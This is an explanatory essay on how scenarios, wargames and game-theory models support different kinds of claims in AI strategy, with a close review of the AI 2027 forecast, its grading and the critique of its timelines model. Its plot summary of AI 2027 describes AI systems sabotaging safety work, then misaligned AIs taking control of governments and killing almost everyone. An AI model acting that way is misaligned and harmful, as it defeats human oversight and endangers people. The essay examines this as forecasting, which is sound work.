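# What narrative scenarios, wargames and formal game models can each establish about AI strategy

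## The three methods and the kinds of claim they are used to support

AI strategy is the study of how states, companies and other organisations are likely to act, and ought to act, as artificial intelligence grows more powerful. The definition in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a survey of the field's vocabulary by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), includes large questions such as whether a few actors or many should hold the most capable systems and which research problems should come first. AI Impacts' *Framing AI strategy* describes the work more practically, as identifying the actors whom someone could influence, listing each actor's options, judging which would be best and which the actor has reason to choose, and then looking for ways to improve the choice.

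Much of the field concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all cognitive tasks at least as well as capable people, and superintelligence, which would be far more capable still. Some strategists expect the first state to build such a system to gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines such an advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI progress suddenly speeds up.

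If a government learned that its rival was six months from a decisive lead in AI, would it bargain with the rival, sabotage the rival's programme, or attack it? In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether the race could tempt states into war, either to secure the advantages of AGI or to deny them to others. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) advises Washington to prepare for a nuclear-armed adversary that threatens force, up to and including nuclear strikes, once it believes an American project is close to a decisive advantage.

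*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives arguments on both sides of whether a state would prevent a rival from building superintelligence. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks may fail to stop a programme. The two leading states, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to picture either going to war over what looks like harmless activity in a data centre. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and the temptation to attack would grow if the rival's systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs better AI at a rising pace.

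History answers only part of this question. States have started preventive wars when they feared a rival's rise, but those rivals were not rising through software, whose strength outsiders cannot count as they count planes or missiles. No government has yet faced the six-month decision, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate, and nobody can run the experiment with real governments. Two governments and a handful of companies matter most, so individual quirks may not cancel out as they tend to in a market of millions, and one leader's temperament or one bad intelligence report could decide the outcome. Researchers who want evidence before the event therefore have to produce it themselves, mostly by writing scenarios, running wargames or solving game models. According to *"Day After" AGI Games*, the American research organisation RAND has run hundreds of simulations of AGI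 crises.

### Scenarios

A scenario is a written account of how events could unfold from a stated starting point. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND in the 1950s, borrowed the word from film and used such accounts to think through how a nuclear war might begin and what might follow. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell brought the practice into business. Before the 1973 oil embargo, they wrote contrasting accounts of the oil market, including one in which prices rose sharply.

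Writers on AI use narrative scenarios in two forms. A forecast scenario is a single scenario that gives its authors' best guess at what will happen. The best known is AI 2027, a detailed account of the coming years published in April 2025. A scenario set is a group of contrasting scenarios that together cover the range of uncertainty, usually without probabilities.

To explore the six-month question, a scenario writer would fix a date, name the two states, decide what each knows, and move forward a step at a time. In March, the president might receive intelligence about the rival's progress, and the advisers might disagree. In April, a cyberattack on a data centre sets the rival's training run back by five weeks. The rival traces the attack, and by June the two governments are talking. The author chooses each event by judgement. A careful author consults experts, uses data where there are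 any, and shows drafts to critics, but the story still moves from sabotage to talks because the author found that the most plausible or the most instructive next step.

In a scenario set, some of that judgement comes earlier. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, built its set *Advanced AI Possible Futures* from nine yes-or-no factors, which allow 512 combinations. The factors include whether AI can greatly speed up AI research and whether the United States and China have each launched a huge project to outpace the other. The team threw out combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into a small number of typical futures. It discarded, for example, those in which the two countries race all-out without AI that speeds up AI research, because it thought governments would be unlikely to escalate that far without such AI. The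 team had therefore partly answered the six-month question before it wrote any narrative.

### Wargames

A wargame is an exercise in which people play opposing actors and their choices change what happens next. *Wargames & the Scientific Method* (Murphy, 2017) adopts a similar definition from the wargaming specialist Peter Perla, who describes a wargame as a model of warfare without real forces, in which events and the players' decisions affect each other. Francis McHugh's looser definition covers any simulation of selected aspects of a conflict that follows set rules, data and procedures and gives people experience or information for real decisions. *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) quotes it with approval. Many games about AI are tabletop exercises, which are short, discussion-based wargames that are led by a facilitator and usually last hours.

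Modern wargaming began in Prussia, where Lieutenant Georg von Reisswitz presented his *Kriegsspiel* to General von Müffling, the chief of the general staff, in the 1820s. Müffling is supposed to have exclaimed, "This is not a game! This is training for war!" before recommending it to the whole army. The U.S. Naval War College took up wargaming in 1887 and still runs games for the navy's leadership.

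A game designer given the six-month question would write an opening briefing, set up a team for each government and perhaps one for the leading companies, and decide what each team knows, what it may do and how much time a turn covers. Six one-month turns would cover the period. The players, not the designer, would then decide whether to bargain, sabotage or strike.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise that was similar to a wargame but not a full one, since the participants were all advising the American president. They first read intelligence reports that China had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, they learned that an American company claimed to have reached AGI itself and wanted government support. Participants who thought that reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage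 pressed for a more aggressive response, while those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some advantage over China in exchange for an understanding with it.

After players choose their moves, somebody else has to adjudicate, which means deciding the consequences by rule, by dice or by a facilitator's judgement. Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game set in 2026 in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator used their judgement to rule that this raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. A designer who preferred rules could have written in advance that a total embargo moves a tension scale up by two points and that an invasion begins at ten. With dice, the moderator might put the chance of invasion at 30% and roll a ten-sided die, with a one,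 two or three meaning war. Military games often mix all three. Compton and colleagues describe how experts at the Naval War College debate each engagement with the help of dice and look-up tables whose probabilities specialists settled beforehand.

So the answer to the six-month question would come from both the players and the adjudicator. The players would decide whether to sabotage the rival, and the adjudicator would decide whether the sabotage worked and whether the rival found out who did it. The players would then make their next choice based on that ruling.

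### Game models

A game model is a mathematical description of players, their options, their information and their payoffs. The modeller solves it to find what the players would choose. The mathematician John von Neumann proved the field's first general theorem in 1928, for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. He and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed a broader theory in a 1944 book. In 1950 John Nash extended the analysis to games with any finite number of players, including those in which the players' interests partly coincide.

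A payoff is a number representing how much a player values an outcome, taking into account everything the player cares about. An equilibrium, often called a Nash equilibrium, is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) illustrate both ideas with a small race game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less effort to limit risk. The country that reaches AGI first gets a payoff of *A*, and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls below 50%, to *x*. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the shared risk of catastrophe.

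This example uses *A* = 10, *B* = 2, *x* = 0.25 and *c* = 1, values chosen only to show the arithmetic. If both countries keep to the baseline, each expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If one accelerates alone, it expects 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − 1 = 7, and the other expects 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 − 1 = 3. If both accelerate, each expects 6 − 1 = 5. Country 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
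|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Country 1 does better by accelerating whether country 2 keeps to the baseline (7 against 6) or accelerates (5 against 3). The same holds for country 2, so the only equilibrium is for both to accelerate. Each then gets 5, although each would have got 6 if both had kept to the baseline. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma.

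If the cost of catastrophe, *c*, rises from 1 to 3, two countries that both stay at the baseline still get 6 each, but a country that accelerates alone gets only 5. Neither has a reason to break away, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration, at 3 each, remains an equilibrium too, because a country that slowed down alone would drop to 1. The change happens when *c* equals (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 2 with these numbers. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this second pattern a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it can count on the other's.

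The six-month question needs a different game, because one side acts and the other responds. Suppose the state that is behind loses 10 if its rival completes the lead. Sabotage has an even chance of preventing that but brings retaliation that lowers the state's payoff by 1, so its expected payoff is −6. A strike is sure to stop the programme but starts a war, which gives the state −20. A bargain gives the state −2, because of the concessions it makes, if the rival keeps it, and −10 if the rival cheats and takes the lead. The rival gets 4 from keeping the bargain and 10 from taking the lead, so it would cheat. The state can foresee this, so it expects −10 from a bargain and chooses sabotage. Now suppose the bargain includes inspectors, and the risk of exposure cuts the rival's payoff from cheating to 3. The rival then keeps the bargain, and the state chooses to bargain because it now expects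 −2.

In a formal game model, the result is deduced from the payoffs, the options and the order of moves. The modeller uses judgement to set these, and anyone who accepts them has to accept the result. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyses a related series of games between the United States and China. In the simplest, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, yet the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. The final addition is a build-up of risks to everyone, which can make cooperation possible.

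### Five kinds of claim

All three methods could lead to the conclusion that the lagging state sabotages its rival, but people who repeat that conclusion may mean quite different things by it.

| Kind of claim | What it asserts | An answer to the six-month question in that form |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | A course of events could happen without contradiction or a missing step | The state could sabotage the rival's programme in time to prevent the lead |
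| Conditional | A result follows if stated assumptions hold | Given the payoffs above and no inspectors, the state does best by sabotage |
| Likelihood | An event has a certain probability in the real world | There is a one-in-five chance that a state in this position will try sabotage |
| Behaviour | People in a given position would do a certain thing | Ministers who learned of the six-month gap would order sabotage before they offered talks |
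| Policy | An action would make outcomes better than the alternatives would | An offer of inspections would prevent more harm than a threat of sabotage |

Some analysts worry that advanced AI could locate a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers and so deprive it of its nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon disputes this possibility claim, arguing that countermeasures could thwart such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. This is the appropriate way to dispute such a claim because it challenges a step in the sequence and doesn't depend on a probability estimate.

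Abraham and colleagues show that both countries in their game accelerate whenever (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. This is a conditional claim, which is true of the game whether or not any real government has such payoffs.

One example of a likelihood claim comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, which estimated a 50% chance that AI would be able to outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The estimate is about the actual world, and many now expect this to happen much sooner.

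Behaviour claims often start from what players do in a game. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports a finding from the developers of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the AI race: governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes turn to military action to keep the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. This finding describes what happened in some games, and it becomes a behaviour claim when somebody extends it to real governments.

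Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the best-known policy claim about the six-month problem in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under this form of deterrence, which they liken to nuclear deterrence, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. A RAND researcher replies in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the basic threat is not credible. Settling the disagreement would require knowing whether sabotage could work (a question of possibility) and whether leaders would order it (a question of behaviour), along with some idea of how the alternatives would turn out.

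## A single detailed forecast: how AI 2027 was built and how it has fared

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, through the years in which AI overtakes people at every kind of intellectual work. Its stated goal is predictive accuracy, so it is fair to compare it with events in the twenty months since.

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. He wrote the scenario with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, the forecaster Eli Lifland, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who redrafted the text to make it more engaging. The group publishes as the AI Futures Project.

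Lifland retells the plot in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI risk. During 2026 OpenBrain's systems become good at coding and start to speed up AI research. Early in 2027 China steals the company's leading model, narrowing its lead. AI systems take over coding and then the rest of the research, reaching superintelligence about a year after coding is automated. Staff notice signs that the systems are sabotaging safety work, and a committee of officials and company leaders must vote on whether to slow down, with China only a few months behind. In one ending the committee votes to continue. Misaligned AIs, whose goals differ from what their makers intended, come to run the United States and China, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending the company slows down for a few months and moves to a safer way of building AI, which works.

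### How the authors chose what happens

The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped all of it and did it again. AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

Lifland explains that a story built from the most likely event at each step can be unlikely as a whole. Suppose something wild has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. The most likely outcome for each month is that nothing wild happens, so a writer who always chooses the most likely outcome will describe three years of calm. But the chance of three calm years is about 33% (0.97^36). The team tried to correct for this by including some strange events, and Lifland thinks they perhaps should have included more.

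On the largest questions, such as when superhuman AI arrives and whether it is misaligned, AI 2027 describes what its authors thought most likely. They also had to fill in finer details that they did not expect to get right. For example, they specified the exact goals that the AIs end up with, and Lifland recalls giving that answer a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

Five supplementary forecasts accompany the story, on computing power, timelines, takeoff (how fast AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence), the goals of AI systems, and security. For computing power, the team more or less calculated first and then wrote the story. For AI goals, the team listed hypotheses and used the likeliest one in the story. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when shifting the plot by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. The takeoff forecast affected the spacing of some milestones,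 but Lifland says that the two forecasts mainly explain the team's reasoning. The timelines supplement justifies the story's 2027 date, which came from Kokotajlo's own judgement when the writing began in early 2024.

The AI 2027 team finished the race ending first and considers it more likely. They added the slowdown ending to show what success might look like, and because a single ending could have made them seem surer than they were. They also tried to write a more robust success, in which making AI safe takes longer than a two- or three-month slowdown and the world finds the extra time, but they could not make the geopolitics believable. Lifland counts this failure as a finding. It is only weak evidence about what is possible, because a few writers may miss a path that exists, even from the premises they chose. The team has since tried again with AI 2040, a scenario built around an international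 agreement.

### The most likely year and the middle year

The title has caused a lasting misunderstanding. When the scenario came out, 2027 was the authors' modal year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning the single year they thought most likely. Their medians were later. The median is the date by which they saw a 50% chance that it would have arrived. The two differ when a distribution is skewed, as in this invented example:

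| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 or earlier | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 15% | 43% |
| 2029 | 11% | 54% |
| 2030 | 9% | 63% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 20% | 83% |
| 2036 or later, or never | 17% | 100% |

No single year is more likely than 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is only 28%, and the cumulative chance does not pass 50% until 2029. Forecasts of this kind usually have a long tail of later dates, because an invention cannot arrive before today but can take decades longer than expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) contains a real example. In August 2026, Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate a leading company's coding by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030, and a 90% chance by October 2070.

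According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence was 2028 when AI 2027 was published, and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, their medians had moved to December 2030 and January 2035, delays of about two and a half and three and a half years. Several newspapers reported the change as a retreat from 2027, which exaggerated it by comparing the old mode, 2027, with a new median.

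AI 2027 claimed only that 2027 was the most likely year for the event it forecast. That is weaker than claiming the event would probably happen by the end of 2027, so confusing the two overstates what the scenario can support. AI 2027 added a note clarifying this to its front page in November 2025, more than seven months after the story went viral.

### Grading the first year

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with what had happened by the end of 2025. For each measurable prediction they estimated a pace, where 100% means that reality kept up with the scenario and 50% means that it moved half as fast. The overall figure was about 65% in February 2026 and about 75% in a July note, after more data had come in. They judged most qualitative predictions to be on pace.

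| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The best score on SWE-bench was 72% at the time of the forecast. AI 2027 predicted a gain of 13 points, and the actual gain was 2.5 points. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but the valuation, which reflects investors' expectations of future revenue, was months behind it.

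In the AI 2027 story, the takeoff runs from the start to the end of 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would begin after 32 months and end after 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, and estimated that the takeoff would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The 65% depends on the averaging method, and the same 15 results can support anything from a bit over half the predicted pace to nearly the full pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* explains that 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which has grown almost on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging within each category first, the paper's preferred method, keeps computing power from dominating and gives 58% to 66%. That preference is reasonable,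 since the main uncertainty is what a given amount of computing power can achieve.

The coding time horizon shows the problem even more clearly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the longest coding tasks that AI can complete reliably, based on how long they take a skilled person. At an 80% success rate, this horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of AI 2027's April 2025 forecasting model that matches the story, which would put progress on schedule. But it had grown at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve printed beside the story, which contained a coding error. A reader relying on that graph would have concluded that the same progress was a third too slow.

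Forecasters can also revise a baseline. The scenario includes estimates of uplift, the speed-up that researchers get from using AI, and the early grade for these was just 17%. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a blog that had criticised the grading, one of the scenario's authors attributed the low figure mostly to a revised estimate of uplift at the start. METR had meanwhile published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. According to the AI Futures Project, the estimate for early 2025 had been too high, and uplift in late 2025 was about where the team had once thought it was at the beginning of the year.

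The forecasters also graded their own predictions, which gives them a lot of discretion on the qualitative ones. They admit that some were easy, including a passage about how companies train their models that was already true when they published it. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review of the predictions for mid-2025, came to a similar view. It found reality about one month behind the forecast and noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

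When the team graded the scenario again in August 2026, they put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, but several specific predictions had missed. In the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese leadership nationalises AI research and directs most new chips to one giant site. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that this does not seem to have happened. The largest numerical error concerned how much the public cares about AI. The scenario also overstated the top American company's lead, placing its competitors 3 to 9 months behind, while the February grading put the real gap between the top American companies at 0 to 2 months. This may be the most important miss for AI strategy, because the slowdown ending depends on the top company having a lead it can give up by slowing down.

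### The November 2026 update

During 2026, the authors' forecasts moved back towards the timeline in AI 2027. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, because coding agents had improved faster than they had expected. By August, his median was November 2027.

The largest change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. On this measure, reality is five months ahead of AI 2027. They all now think that in 2027 a company will probably have AI that does its research better than the best human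 team would, unless somebody deliberately slows progress.

The 75% pace in July and the five-month lead in November can both be right. The 75% is an average over benchmarks, money, computing power and other indicators. The November figure covers only how much AI speeds up the making of better AI, which is the one quantity that drives the plot. If the November figure is right, it is more important evidence than a dozen benchmark scores.

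It also rests on much less evidence. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times, and the 80% is a guess. At 1.3 times, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2, and most of the lead would disappear. The result also greatly surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given a speed-up this large by November a chance of less than 4%. The story they wrote by hand in 2024 and 2025 was closer on this point than the model they had spent another year improving.

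### Kokotajlo's earlier forecast

Part of the trust in AI 2027 comes from "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post that Kokotajlo wrote alone in August 2021, which described each year from 2022 to 2026 in the same way. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted that models would reason in chains of thought, that companies would spend $100 million on a training run, and that the United States would impose sweeping controls on chip exports.

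*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) marks every prediction for the first three years.

| Verdict | For 2022 | For 2023 | For 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Ambiguous or partly correct | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Number of predictions | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

(The original gives two of the verdict totals as 8 and 6, but they should be 9 and 7.) A little over half of the predictions were right and a fifth were wrong, with most of the errors in the last year. Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, lists some of the misses. Kokotajlo expected the chip controls in mid-2024 and expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a wave of AI propaganda that never came.

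This is an impressive record for a field in which many experts foresaw none of it, but it is weaker evidence for AI 2027 than it may appear, for two reasons. First, many people wrote in 2021 about the future of AI, and readers went back to this post because it had turned out well, so some of its success may be luck. Second, the 2021 story stops before artificial general intelligence. Kokotajlo says in his introduction to AI 2027, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, that he had meant to continue it that far but "chickened out". His record therefore covers only the years in which people still do the research. AI 2027 is most controversial about the period after that, and it warns that everything beyond 2026 is much less well grounded than what comes before.

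### The dispute over the timelines model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal took apart the timelines forecast and its code. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, concentrates on how the authors extended METR's time horizon into the future. They gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05 months, the one after that about 3.65, and so on. These times add up to a finite sum:

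4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

After 45 months the horizon has doubled infinitely often. The starting horizon does not appear in the formula, so the horizon would reach infinity on the same day whether AI could initially do tasks lasting a nanosecond or 15 minutes.

Titotal also ran the model backwards and found it implied that AI research was going 66% faster in early 2025 than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had guessed a gain of 3% to 30% from AI tools. METR's 11 data points were also too few to choose between very different forecasts. Titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, about equally well to the data, but one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Six such curves, each with a plausible story behind it, put the arrival of superhuman coders anywhere from 2026 to never.

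The team replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They blamed the backward run on a bug, and fixing it alone moved the model's median by nine months. They conceded that the printed graph did not come from the model, and explained that it was wrong because the code had made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself. They agreed that many curves fit the data. They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. After all the corrections, the median date for a superhuman coder on Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

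They kept the accelerating curve. They argue that if AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its horizon is infinite by definition, and a horizon can only become infinite in finite time by growing faster than exponentially. On the nanosecond starting horizon, they reply that anyone who lowers the starting point should also lengthen the first doubling, because the difficulty of doubling the horizon depends on how capable the AI already is.

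The second answer seems right. The first shows that the curve has to bend upward at some point, but not that it bends before 2027, which the forecast needed. For that, Lifland relies on an intuition that going from a one-month task to a four-month task takes fewer new skills than going from a one-hour task to a four-hour task.

Titotal's broader complaint is that people were making life decisions based on a shoddy model. The forecasters reply that everyone who plans a career already assumes some date, and that modelling plus intuition beats intuition alone. This is reasonable, but a forecast that shifts by more than two years when someone checks the code cannot support a claim about a particular year. Titotal was right about the bugs, but correcting them did not change the story, because its date had never come from the model. For the same reason, refuting the model does not rule out 2027.

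### What detail costs

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given that all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. With twenty steps it is about 1%. This multiplication is valid only for conditional probabilities. If 80% is instead each step's overall probability, the chance of the whole sequence depends on how the steps are related. It could be as high as 80%, if the steps either all happen or all fail to happen, or as low as zero.

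A story cannot be more probable than its least probable part. Lifland recalls an estimate of 10% to 20% for the chance that AIs would have the goals AI 2027 gives them. By that estimate, the full story could be no more likely.

Adding detail to a story cannot make it more probable, but readers often think it does. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in experiments published in 1983. In the best known, they described a woman called Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear protests. They asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

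Another of their experiments is closer to AI strategy. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate because it gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension that they had not thought of.

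AI 2027 provides reasons of this sort throughout. The theft explains the race, the race explains the vote, and the vote explains the catastrophe. Lifland says one strength of scenarios is that they make the subject feel more pressing and real than an abstract argument does. That is true, but the same effect misled the Istanbul forecasters. Tversky and Kahneman found that when they asked how many out of 100 people fitted a description, instead of asking for a percentage, the share of respondents who made the error fell from about two thirds to about a quarter. A reader of AI 2027 could similarly ask in how many of 100 possible futures China steals the model, and in how many of those the committee then votes to race.

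### Which predictions separate the rival views

Defenders of detailed scenarios can reasonably reply that the authors never expected the particulars to come true, and that a story can get the mechanism right even if its details are wrong. Lifland thinks the ending is overdetermined once misaligned AIs run everything, and that the biological weapon is just one way of getting there. The 11% above is the chance of one exact path, and many other paths may lead to the same outcome.

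But this answer replaces the claim that these things will happen with the claim that a particular mechanism is at work, and the new claim needs its own test. Otherwise a defender can dismiss every miss as a detail and count every hit as confirmation. The useful predictions are those that are likely if the scenario's view is right and unlikely if a rival view is right.

Suppose a reader gives the AI 2027 view a 10% chance of being right. If news arrives that was 60% likely on that view and 50% likely on the rival view, the reader should raise that chance to about 12%. If the news was instead 50% likely on the AI 2027 view and only 5% likely on the rival view, the reader should raise it to about 53%.

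Most of what the AI 2027 team has graded so far is news of the first kind. Almost everybody who followed AI in early 2025 expected clumsy agents that would book trips and order food. Benchmark scores also do little to test the scenario. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that Lifland and the company Mechanize disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about what a high score means. AI 2027's forecast for SWE-bench was too high, but this is weak evidence against the scenario because respondents to a general forecasting survey also guessed too high. Revenue is a partial exception. The same respondents underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by half, and AI 2027 came much closer. But someone who thinks AI is a very profitable but ordinary technology can accept the revenue figures and reject the rest of the scenario.

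Faster engineering is also a weak test, because people who doubted the date would have predicted it too. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that Anthropic's forecast will probably prove false, but still expects AI to about double the speed of research engineering inside the leading companies by then.

The disagreement is sharpest over the feedback loop. AI 2027 depends on an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone, without waiting for new chip factories. Titotal is confident that such an explosion will not work. METR's November estimate of a 1.7-times speed-up is the strongest evidence for the scenario's mechanism so far. It covers the overall pace of progress, including the time that experiments take, and not just how fast engineers write code. It does not settle the disagreement, because 1.7 could be an early point on a rising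 curve or the level at which diminishing returns set in. Whether the figure keeps rising through 2027 would separate the two views.

The predictions about governments also distinguish AI 2027 from other forecasts of rapid AI progress, but they have fared worse. AI 2027 predicted that Beijing would merge its AI companies into one national project, which many people who expect rapid progress do not expect, and by August 2026 it had not done so. This should lower confidence in the parts of the story that describe how states behave, including the theft and the vote, even if the technical part holds up. A trend line can inform a forecast of computing power, but nothing comparable exists for a decision by the Chinese leadership, so AI 2027 had to rely on its authors' judgement and exercises.

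In the story, AI takes one year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. AI 2027 calls this takeoff speed roughly a median guess and adds that it could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, so the change could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. A forecaster who expects it to take four years would fall within that range while disagreeing with almost every scene set in 2027.

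## Scenario sets and scenarios that test a policy

When nobody can say whether the change will take ten weeks or five years, a writer can describe several possible futures. A planner can then work out what her plan would need in each one, without deciding which will come true.

### Building a set

A scenario set starts with a list of drivers, the factors that could push events in different directions. CFG began with 25 and kept the nine that seemed to vary most independently of each other. It dropped a public backlash against AI because a backlash would matter mainly through its effect on other drivers, for instance by making a treaty more likely. It dropped job losses because they follow from how capable AI becomes.

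Scenario writers next decide which values each driver can take. CFG allowed only yes or no, and set a threshold for yes. AI research counts as automated if AI agents can speed up the whole process at least threefold. A multilateral agreement counts only if it binds at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China. Without such thresholds, two readers could agree that a scenario includes a treaty but have quite different treaties in mind.

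The next step is to discard most of the possible combinations, which number 512 in CFG's case. CFG's team looked at pairs and triplets of values instead of whole futures. This saves a lot of work, because ruling out one pair removes every combination that contains it, which is a quarter of the total. The four exclusions CFG describes would together leave 210 of the 512.

CFG excluded one group of futures because their conditions nearly contradict each other. In these futures, a single developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else, the US leads China by less than a year, and there is no multilateral agreement that could put a joint project in front. The conditions conflict only if the front-runner is not Chinese, which the team had to assume. CFG also left out futures with powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but no large-scale misuse of them. It says these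 futures are not unlikely, but are less relevant to policymakers.

The last step is to group the remaining combinations and write them up. CFG's team sorted them into about ten typical futures, drafted a year-by-year account of each, and asked 20 experts for comments. *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios, which range from a plateau in AI's abilities to a runaway take-off. Several have more than one ending.

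The British government used a similar method. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set of scenarios from 2023. For the 2023 set, officials and more than 70 experts chose five drivers with two extreme values each. The team cut the 32 possible combinations to 13 by testing each value against every other, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 version has six drivers, because reviewers wanted to separate how widely people use AI from what it does to jobs, and it scores each driver from 1 to 5. The team rewrote all five stories but kept many of the old themes.

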